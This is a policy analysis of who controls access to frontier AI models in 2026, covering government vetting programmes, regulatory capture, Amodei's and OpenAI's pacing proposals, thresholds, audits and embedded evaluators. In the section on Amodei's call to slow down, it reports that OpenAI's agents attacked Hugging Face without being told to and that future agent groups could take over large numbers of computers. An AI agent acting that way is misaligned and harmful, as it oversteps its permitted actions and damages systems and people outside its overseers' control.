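In July the government's role appeared to grow. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central government body with authority to decide which partners could use new models. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that Anthropic's Glasswing list and OpenAI's Daybreak list now required government approval. The White House said that participation was voluntary, in effect denying that it approved releases.

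CNBC relied on unnamed sources, so its account needs some caution. Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense, because a developer may be free to stay out of the programme but need approval for each partner once it joins. The June order made the selection of partners a joint task, which is less than a government veto. But if either side can refuse a partner, a partner the government refuses is excluded just as it would be under a veto.

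Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. The June order asked for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. If Gold Eagle grew out of that clearinghouse, it acquired a power over customers that the order had not given.

The White House reviewed its framework for vetting models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Two days later, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller AI developers. Critics worried that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start.

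A small developer that doesn't know the framework can't tell whether its next model is likely to be covered or how much time to allow for a review. Its larger competitors, which know it, can plan for both, so the secrecy gives them an advantage even if the rules are fair.

Since then, the most visible restrictions have eased. Anthropic has restored Fable 5, and in November it released two successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has put GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model than Sol, on general sale. The companies' published access rules now describe a joint review with the government only for Anthropic's highest tier, Specialized Access. But a developer could still be clearing partners or releases under the unpublished framework.

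### Criteria, reasons and appeals

The start-up that tests other firms' software would have needed the administration's approval to get access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It couldn't have compared itself with the approved customers, because OpenAI hadn't named them. The NSA's tests wouldn't have helped either, because they were classified and measured models rather than customers.

Officials have a reason to keep some of this secret. A published set of cyber tests could show attackers which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But the government could have published which kinds of customer it would accept, how long it would take to decide and which office was responsible. A testing firm can learn from Anthropic's October rules which credentials to prepare, so in that respect the private programme is now more open than the government's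 was.

The June order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, but a developer has other options. Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department over its two models, and it had already sued over the Pentagon's designation. OpenAI's Sam Altman got a meeting with the commerce secretary two days before the Sol announcement. A start-up missing from a list of 20 customers probably can't get such a meeting, and it has no formal decision to challenge.

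Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." She was also arguing for her own solution, since she is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight to a civilian body. Her description fits the Sol release better than the June order, which at least specifies the officials responsible and the length of the review.

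Public control removed one source of bias. Anthropic sells a software scanner, Claude Security, so it has a commercial reason to keep a model from companies that sell competing scanners. The government doesn't sell a scanner and has no such reason, but it would gain one if it bought shares in leading AI companies, an idea Trump has raised.

It also made political bias possible. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it disabled the company's models, and officials could favour some customers for similar reasons. The government also restricted OpenAI and gave Mythos 5 back to defenders within about two weeks, which is some evidence that it was not simply taking revenge, but the public record is too thin to settle the question. The third step of the June order makes partner selection a joint decision, so a company can now be denied access because the developer sees it as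 a competitor or because officials dislike it.

### Regulatory capture

Companies can influence a general rule even though it applies to every developer and the legislature writes it in public. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape public rules meant to restrain them so that the rules serve their interests instead.

The economist George Stigler's classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually acquire regulation and have it designed mainly for their own benefit. A few firms can each gain a great deal from a rule, so they organise to get it, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight it. According to Stigler, firms want subsidies, control over new competitors, limits on substitute products and help in keeping prices up. An AI safety rule could easily give them control over new competitors and limit substitutes, for instance by requiring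 a licence for new developers or restricting open-weight models.

Bruce Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that such rules often have two kinds of supporter. Baptists argue publicly for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also want the ban because they profit when it closes their legal competitors for a day.

Yandle's account doesn't imply that the law is bad, since drinking may do real harm even if bootleggers profit from the law. An AI company can include both kinds of supporter, since its researchers may fear a catastrophe while its investors welcome fewer competitors.

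Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, as an example of what regulatory capture can do. The board approved no new major carrier in 40 years, so existing airlines didn't need to offer better flights to keep new ones out.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In his September essay, the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown. AI models had begun to help build their successors across the industry, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

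Anthropic's CEO proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that developers in democratic countries coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him explaining that legislation is slow, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. Anthropic committed only to letting the evaluators in. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this commitment let others watch Anthropic but didn't slow it down.

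In the second part, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from voluntary coordination to legal rules. Anthropic had by then delayed training its next model, which weakened the earlier criticism somewhat. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in full. The last column below applies the economics of raising rivals' costs to each principle.

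| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training, internal use and release; public reports of serious incidents | Mostly a fixed cost, so heavier for a smaller covered developer |
| Testing and audits | Tests by an agency or licensed third party; the authorities can block training, internal use or release | Depends on fees, waiting times and who gets a licence to test |
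| Independent evaluators | Outsiders with access similar to an employee's | Mostly a fixed cost |
| Waiting period | A delay of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve the next one | Heaviest for the developer with the strongest model |
| Safety standards | Stronger protections for more capable models; the authorities can block models that fall short | Favours developers that already have such protections |

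The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic is testing a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. It will still use the model for safety work during those 14 days.

The waiting period would burden the leading developer. Suppose a new model makes its developer's research 50% faster, and the developer spends six months working on the next generation. Without a wait, it does as much work in those six months as it would have done in nine at the old speed. With a 90-day wait, it works at the old speed for three months and at the new speed for three, doing 7.5 months' worth. A competitor without such a model does six months' worth either way. In this example, the rule halves the leader's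 gain from three months to one and a half.

This rule is nearly the opposite of those Salop and Scheffman describe, because it would burden the sponsor more than most of its rivals. A sponsor trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to start with it. However, the rule would also slow a challenger that overtook Anthropic, and the 14-day trial sets Anthropic back much less than the proposed law would. In the same example, Anthropic gives up about a quarter of a month's research in the trial.

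The power to block a model has more potential to exclude competitors. An agency that used it would again be making decisions about particular companies, as the government did in June. Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures, which would be a large improvement on an unpublished framework. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. His objection is hard to dismiss after the events of June, though published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of it.

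Amodei also wrote that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Large companies often want federal law to block stricter state rules and to shield companies that comply from liability.

### OpenAI's memo of the same day

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed two principles for industry standards. The first would limit how far AI can surpass people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they cross each new capability threshold.

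The memo argues that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind competitors. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether others followed comparable standards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the memo also says OpenAI wants a competitive industry in which many companies can succeed. It adds that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than surrender human control, and it asks other leading developers to promise the same (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

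OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N actual pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A lower perplexity is better. Suppose a model gives three words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

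Perplexity depends on how a model divides the text. Another model might split the same three words into six pieces and also give the whole text a probability of 1/64. It predicts the text as well as the first model, but its perplexity is 2. Developers can correct for this by counting letters instead of pieces, but they also need to use the same test text. If the text is secret and belongs to one company, competitors have to trust that company's score.

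Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he admitted it is hard to compare across developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has promised to publish, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity can still be useful, and OpenAI proposes to combine it with other tests. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure. But an industry limit based on one company's private test would give that company some of the power that Unocal allegedly sought over gasoline.

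The memo doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. According to Diario TI, the two proposals differ mainly in who decides, with OpenAI relying on agreement among developers and Anthropic on law. A private agreement to stop at a threshold would also be a joint limit on output, which the developers would struggle to defend under US antitrust law. But OpenAI's position goes beyond the memo, as its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had called for mandatory national safety rules in September.

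### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could help everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

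Sacks changed his emphasis after Amodei's September essay. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he added that they had good commercial reasons to slow down, since they could face huge damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He argued that demanding a regulatory framework as a condition of slowing down would suggest that their aim was regulatory capture.

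He was right that they could slow down alone, and both later did to some extent. But his argument depends on the duopoly. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last of them ranks first on one index of coding agents. If other companies can take the lead when Anthropic waits, a voluntary delay does less for safety than a rule that covers all of them. Liability alone doesn't fully solve this either, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and so has too little reason to prevent one.

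Sacks also complained about delay. In August he called federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). The concern is reasonable. If four developers finish a model in the same month and an agency tests one at a time for 30 days each, the last waits 120 days for a result. That is longer than the usual gap between leading American developers, so the order of the queue could decide which company leads. Licensed private testers could shorten the queue if there were enough of them.

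The argument about fixed costs comes mostly from commentators who share Sacks's view. Townhall argued that a large company can easily absorb the cost of audits and a start-up cannot. The economics are sound, but audit costs can exclude only companies that must be audited. Amodei's principles apply to developers at or near the frontier, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit too. The Townhall article imagines a rule based on model size and says that Anthropic would clear the threshold while start-ups would not. But such a rule would impose duties only above the threshold, so start-ups below it would be exempt.

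The exemption doesn't help a start-up that wants to reach the frontier. The start-up would have to pay for compliance before its new model earned much revenue, so investors might not fund it. A company that never forms for this reason is harder to observe than one that goes bankrupt.

### Small developers and open-weight models

Exempting small developers also weakens safety, because a model's danger depends on its capabilities, not its developer's revenue. A small company might use distillation to produce a dangerous model for less than the first developer spent. If it then published the weights, it couldn't withdraw the model or keep the safeguards in place.

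Townhall estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and presents this as a reason to leave open models unregulated. The estimate is also the best argument for regulating them. If it is right, an ability that Anthropic restricts in August would be available in December, without a classifier or vetting, to anyone with enough computers, so a rule that applied only to the largest companies would provide about four months of protection.

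Supporters of an exemption for open models can argue that these models also help defenders and that many are harmless. Both points support a threshold based on tested ability. A company's duties would then depend on how dangerous its model was, regardless of the company's size. Such a rule might still end the open release of the most capable models, which would hurt Meta and Chinese developers more than Anthropic or OpenAI. As with a standard that developers write together, that burden is justified only if the danger is grave and no milder safeguard would work.

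A capability threshold also requires someone to test small developers' models before anyone knows whether they are dangerous. Small developers therefore bear at least some of the fixed cost, unless the public pays for the first test.

American meat inspection shows how much it can matter who pays. According to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, Chicago's large meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress strengthened the law in 1906, Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay for the inspectors, but the packers wanted the Treasury to keep paying, and they won. The law also extended federal requirements to their smaller competitors, which had fewer sales to spread the other costs of compliance over.

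The newsletter describes this as regulatory capture, and the large packers clearly benefited. But public payment for inspectors also helped the small packers, who would have had the most trouble paying. The rule suited the companies and probably made meat safer, as Yandle would have expected.

### Evidence that would separate capture from sincere support

A company that sincerely wants a safety rule and one that wants to use it to exclude competitors may give the same arguments for it. They are more likely to differ over details, especially when an amendment would keep the protection but remove the company's advantage.

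| Evidence | Suggests capture | Suggests sincere support |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct before the law | The company waits until rivals must comply | It adopts costly parts of the rule first |
| Liability | It wants compliance to protect it from lawsuits | It accepts the rule and liability together |
| Choice of testers | It insists on an organisation it has ties to | It accepts any competent tester |
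| Costs for smaller developers | It opposes public funding or simpler procedures | It supports them if the tests stay as strict |
| A safe competing method | It wants the law to require its own method | It accepts any method with an equal result |
| Lobbying records | Private drafts add burdens unrelated to danger | Private and public positions match |

Anthropic does fairly well on the first two rows. It has delayed training, and Amodei opposes using compliance as a shield against liability. Townhall had criticised his September essay for omitting product liability, and he addressed that directly in the November essay. He also opposes a federal law that would override stricter state laws. This position burdens Anthropic too, though differing state rules are easier for a company with many lawyers to handle than for a smaller covered company.

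The first row is less clear than it looks. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing leading models while they called for a slower pace. Anthropic had also just listed its shares, raising $81.3 billion on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A reputation for safety may help it attract customers and investors. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the second essay, but one day's rise in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of that.

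Sacks says METR, which Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Townhall supports a related claim by tracing money from Anthropic investors to groups that spread a former employee's warning about AI. METR is not one of those groups, so the donations don't show that it would favour Anthropic, but they do give lawmakers a reason to ask about METR's own funding and to license several evaluators. If Anthropic resisted the licensing of several evaluators, Sacks's accusation would become much more plausible.

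The other rows will be more informative once Congress has a detailed bill, because an investigator could then compare Anthropic's private comments on the draft with Amodei's essays. The most useful evidence would come from a provision that costs Anthropic money and helps a competitor without making anyone less safe, such as a publicly funded first test for small developers.

Once a law takes effect, its results matter more than its sponsors' motives. Few new developers, long waits for approval and no measurable improvement in safeguards would together suggest that the law mainly protected established companies. Regulators would have to inspect the safeguards themselves, because paperwork can mislead. thezvi worries that companies could easily game mandatory risk reports, and cites Anthropic's decision to write a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own policy.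 A law that companies can satisfy on paper would impose most of its fixed costs on smaller developers without protecting the public.

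## Designs that limit exclusion

Several designs could make a safety rule harder to use against competitors while keeping most of its protection. Most of them come from older fields such as building codes, telecommunications and accounting. There is evidence of how they work in those fields, but hardly any yet from AI.

### Published criteria, reasons and appeal

The Aspen Digital authors, who object to companies privately choosing the early users of strong cyber models, want a public framework that answers five questions:

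1. Who is eligible? They suggest organisations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology puts them in a special position to find important flaws. Applicants should be able to see the criteria and the procedure.
2. What must participants do? They should handle the model securely, test in a structured way, share lessons quickly and coordinate with their peers.
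3. In what order do they get access? Access should come in phases, so that repairs can begin before more people have the model.
4. Who convenes the process? The authors suggest existing bodies, such as the federal agencies responsible for each industry, the councils that represent each industry's companies, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
5. Who defines the rules? The authors want clear terms of use, thresholds for misuse and penalties set in advance, but they don't name anyone to write them.

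Published criteria make it harder to refuse a competitor quietly, because the competitor can show that it meets them. But the criteria themselves can exclude some firms. A hospital network or a telephone company would easily qualify, while a start-up that tests other firms' software would have to argue that it was in a special position to find flaws, which is hard to prove before it has used the model.

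The answer about conveners has a similar weakness. The four authors all work for Comcast, and two of them hold posts on committees of the communications industry's council. If such a council helped choose who got access, established companies would be judging firms that might compete with them. The council would know the industry's software well, so it could reasonably advise on which systems matter most, but someone else should decide which applicants get access.

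The five questions also leave out what happens after a refusal. A refused applicant needs a written reason that identifies the criterion it failed, and an appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision and doesn't profit from it. The European Union's AI Act gives developers something similar. If the European Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. That is a long wait in this industry, and the procedure doesn't help a developer's customers.

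The common procedures for disclosing software flaws, which include the international standard ISO/IEC 29147, have been cited as a precedent. They suggest that competitors can agree on how to handle dangerous information. But they mostly govern what the finder of a flaw tells the vendor. They don't require anyone to choose among rival firms that all want the same advantage, so they provide little evidence about whether such a choice would be fair.

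### Standards bodies that no single interest controls

An independent standards body, rather than developers alone, could write the criteria. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose an as yet untried scheme that divides AI systems into three tiers, from teaching models that anyone may use to frontier models for vetted organisations. They prefer to have an independent body publish its criteria and certify each system, rather than let developers assign the tiers or write thresholds into law.

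Such a body could gain the power that the engineers' society and the fire association had in the boiler and conduit cases. The US government already has a test for whether a standards body is fair. In Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. A body that produces such standards must have five attributes.

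| Attribute | Meaning | Abuse it would hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on fair terms | A club of leading developers |
| Balance | Many kinds of party take part and none dominates | Steel companies outvoting a plastic product |
| Due process | Published procedures, notice, time to comment and a fair way to settle disputes | One member answering a question about a competitor alone |
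| Appeal | An impartial hearing of complaints about procedure | A competitor waiting months for a correction |
| Consensus | General agreement after the members have considered objections | A bare majority imposing its own product |

Open membership can let one interest group dominate a vote. Allied Tube could fill the fire association's meeting with supporters because almost anyone who paid could join and vote. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, has traditionally applied a stricter rule to safety standards: no interest group may hold more than a third of the seats on the deciding committee. Developers could then hold at most four seats on a committee of twelve. They would still argue about who counts as a developer, since Microsoft trains models, sells other companies' models and owns part of OpenAI.

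California has adopted part of this approach. Senate Bill 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for assessing AI. The groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so competitors can object if one of them tries to write its own method into a standard. But the law doesn't limit developers' share of the seats, and the largest ones could agree on a rule that hurts smaller ones. The agency makes the final decision, which reduces this risk.

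Circular A-119 leaves two problems open. Its appeals concern procedure, so a company that received a fair hearing can't appeal on the grounds that the standard is technically wrong. Consensus is also slow, and a formal standard often takes years to write, while developers release new models every few months. A standards body could use the slow process for lasting rules, such as who votes and who hears appeals, and a faster one to update its technical tests. The small group that updates the tests would then need the same balance of interests.

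### Fair licences for methods that competitors need

Even a balanced standards body may conclude that the best standard requires one company's technology. This happens often in telecommunications, because a phone can't connect to a network without using many firms' patents. Standards bodies therefore ask patent holders to promise, before the vote, to license the necessary patents to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If a holder refuses, the body may design the standard to avoid its patent.

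The timing of a patent holder's promise matters because the holder is in a much weaker position before the standard exists. To be useful, the promise must also cover every patent the standard requires. SawStop offered one patent for the table saw rule and then sued a competitor over three others.

There is good evidence that courts can enforce such promises, though not quickly. Motorola had promised fair terms for patents used in video and Wi-Fi standards. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each product that used them, or $4.50 on a $200 games console. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that a fair royalty was about half a cent per unit for the video patents and about 3.5 cents for the Wi-Fi patents. An appeals court upheld the result in 2015. The promise protected Microsoft, but a start-up probably couldn't have paid for five years of litigation.

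Licensing would work less well for AI safeguards than for patented inventions, because developers mostly keep their safeguards secret. A patent is public, so a licensee only needs permission. A company that licensed a classifier would also need the model itself, help adjusting it, and its training examples, some of which would describe weapons.

Developers could avoid part of this problem by selling a testing service. Suppose a law required every developer to test its classifiers with a tool as good as Anthropic's internal jailbreak finder. Anthropic could let an independent laboratory run its tool on competitors' classifiers without giving competitors the tool. The laboratory would report a classifier's weaknesses only to its developer and charge every developer the same rates. It would need very strong security because it would hold both a powerful attack tool and a list of the weaknesses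 in every developer's classifiers.

### Free access to standards that become law

Small firms need access to the standards they must follow. Legislators often make a private standard binding by naming it in a law without reprinting it, and the organisation that wrote it may then charge for copies.

*American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023) dealt with this practice. Three standards organisations, including the fire association from the conduit case, sued a non-profit that had posted their standards online without permission. A federal appeals court in Washington held that posting standards for non-commercial use was fair use, an exception to copyright, when governments had incorporated those standards into law. The organisations had argued that free copies would ruin the sales that fund their work. The judges found that they had produced no economic analysis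 showing harm, even though the non-profit had been posting standards for about fifteen years.

The price of a document is a small part of the cost of compliance, so the ruling removes only a minor barrier. It matters more as protection against secret rules, since a competitor can't challenge a standard it hasn't read. But that protection is limited, because the court decided a question of copyright and didn't order anyone to publish a confidential document. The ruling would therefore not have forced the White House to publish its framework for vetting models.

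Some parts of an AI standard lose their value when published. Suppose a standard allows no more than 5 of 1,000 test attacks to get past a classifier. If the standards body published all 1,000, developers could train their classifiers on them and pass without becoming much safer. It could instead publish the pass mark, the scoring method and 50 sample attacks, and share the other 950 only with licensed testers. A small developer could then practise on the samples and estimate its score without seeing the withheld attacks.

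### Duties that start at a threshold

Governments can limit fixed costs by exempting small developers. Illinois combines a size threshold with a revenue threshold. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

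The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act, sets two levels of duties. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a short report with each release, report serious incidents within 72 hours and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If such a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the developer must also publish a full safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and, from 2028, pay for a yearly audit.

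Based on computing power alone, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, and a developer can argue that a larger one poses no such risk.

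Three invented developers show what each kind of threshold would catch.

| Developer | Illinois audit | EU systemic-risk duties | Duties based on tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, $60 billion in revenue, 3 × 10^26 operations, no dangerous capability | Yes | Presumed | No |
| Well-funded laboratory, no revenue yet, 2 × 10^26 operations, expert at cyberattack | No, only the lighter duties | Presumed | Yes |
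| Twenty-person start-up, 5 × 10^24 operations, expert at cyberattack through distillation | No | Only if the Commission designates the model | Yes, if someone tests it |

A revenue threshold is easy to check and exempts firms that can't afford an audit, but revenue doesn't measure danger. The laboratory in the second row may have billions of dollars from investors and could easily pay for an audit. A threshold that also counted research spending, such as the one Anthropic has proposed, would cover it.

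The problem in the third row is harder to fix. The Illinois text counts the computing power a developer uses to train a model and later modify it, but not the computing power another company used to train the model whose answers the start-up copied. Toh and Jain warn more generally that computing power becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities as training gets more efficient.

A capability threshold fits the danger best. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* describes a federal bill that uses one, the AI Incident Reporting Act, and calls the approach tricky but great in theory. The difficulty is testing small developers without burdening them.

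A government could fund a cheap first test and require a full audit only for models that the test flags. Suppose 200 models a year exceed a low computing threshold, a first test costs $50,000 and a full audit costs $2 million. Auditing all 200 would cost $400 million. Testing them all would cost $10 million, and auditing ten flagged models would add $20 million. But if the test missed one dangerous model in ten, those models would get no audit, and a published open-weight model can't be withdrawn. The government should therefore set a strict pass mark, even if the test then flags some safe models. This would still cost far less than auditing every model.

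Companies also worry that a regulator will change a threshold. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi reports that the FRONTIER Act would require licences only from developers with very large revenue and AI spending, and that an early critic objected that the regulator could change those figures. thezvi replies that no law can both deal with catastrophic risk and guarantee that anyone may always publish any open model. He is right, but a law could require the regulator to give public notice, explain its reasons and wait before lowering a threshold, which would give small developers time to prepare.

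### Independent auditors

An auditor can find exclusion that a refused applicant can't see. Suppose a developer accepts 160 of 200 qualified non-competitors but only 12 of 40 qualified competitors. Each refused competitor knows only that the developer refused it. An auditor who reads all 240 files can see that the developer accepted 80% of non-competitors and 30% of competitors, and can ask for an explanation.

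The Illinois audit wouldn't necessarily cover how a developer treats competitors. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks and reports, which doesn't mention the subject. The auditor could examine refusals if the developer's own framework promised equal treatment, but developers have little reason to promise this unless a law requires it.

To protect the auditor's independence, the Illinois text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

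The developer redacts the report, including the copy that goes to the state. It may redact for reasons including public safety and trade secrets, but it has to describe each redaction and justify it as far as it safely can, which is better than letting it delete text silently. But a finding that a developer's access rule hurts competitors might reveal how the rule works, and the developer could claim that as a trade secret and redact it. The law would be stronger if the auditor had to confirm each redaction.

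Under California's SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, and must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, so it imposes no direct cost on start-ups, although customers may come to expect a certificate.

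Legislators removed a more exclusionary feature before SB 813 passed. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have made courts presume that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care. A developer that couldn't afford certification would have been more likely to lose a lawsuit, even if its model was equally safe. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

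Financial auditing suggests that rules about payment help but don't guarantee independence. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. AI auditors may find it harder to stay independent because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with five possible clients has reason to avoid angering any of them, even if no payment depends on the audit's result.

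Audits also add to fixed costs. To reduce duplication, Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal rule that the state considers at least equivalent. No such rule exists yet, so a developer that operates in several states may have to meet each state's requirements separately.

### Evaluators inside the developers

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch decisions as people make them, whereas a yearly auditor sees what the developer has already done. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", according to Townhall. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. Elon Musk joined the call for a slower pace, according to Holland & Knight, but his endorsement didn't commit SpaceXAI to admitting evaluators.

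Embedded evaluators could indirectly help a competitor. If a developer claims that a model is too dangerous to share with outside security firms, an evaluator can see whether the developer's own sales team uses it without the same precautions, which is difficult to learn from outside. But the evaluator would need permission to examine commercial decisions as well as safety tests, and Amodei gave safety as the purpose of embedding evaluators.

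The arrangement lets the developer choose its evaluator. Amodei named METR as a suitable organisation, and Townhall responded that Congress should ask who hired the evaluator. This is a fair question even if METR is honest, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose another. Neither company's pledge publicly settled who would pay. METR has previously said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits. If it kept to that policy, donors would pay, and their ties to developers would matter.

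| | Illinois auditor | California verifier | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer, within limits on competence and conflicts | The developer, from those the state has designated | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, whatever the result | Not settled in public |
| What they examine | Compliance with the act | Risks of a model or system | Training, internal systems and safety practices |
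| What the public sees | The report, with the developer's redactions | The verifier's methods and funding changes | What the agreement with the developer allows |

The last row matters most because none of the twelve published frameworks promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. An agreement could let the developer remove hazardous details but not conclusions, and let the evaluator say publicly that something is missing. Without such terms, an embedded evaluator may reassure the public about a company even though it isn't free to describe the company's faults.

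A public body could assign evaluators to companies rather than let companies choose their own. It could also rotate the evaluators, as many countries require for the partners who lead financial audits. The US Commerce Department's AI institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many before release, according to aicentral, so the government has some capacity for this work. Rotation has a drawback, because an evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic brings knowledge of OpenAI's plans. If that knowledge influenced Anthropic's release dates, the evaluator would have helped the two companies coordinate without meeting.

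### Two proposals on cooperation

Developers also want to cooperate directly, but outsiders fear what those developers would agree to. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two proposals address this fear in opposite ways.

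*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes antitrust protection for developers that cooperate on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. In exchange, developers that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models, which would be valuable to competitors. They would publish these on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

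The trade would offset part of the advantage group members gain over outsiders. A start-up could run a published model on its own computers, and no developer could later cut off its access, as OpenAI did to Cursor. Many hosting companies could offer the same model, which would push its price towards the cost of computing.

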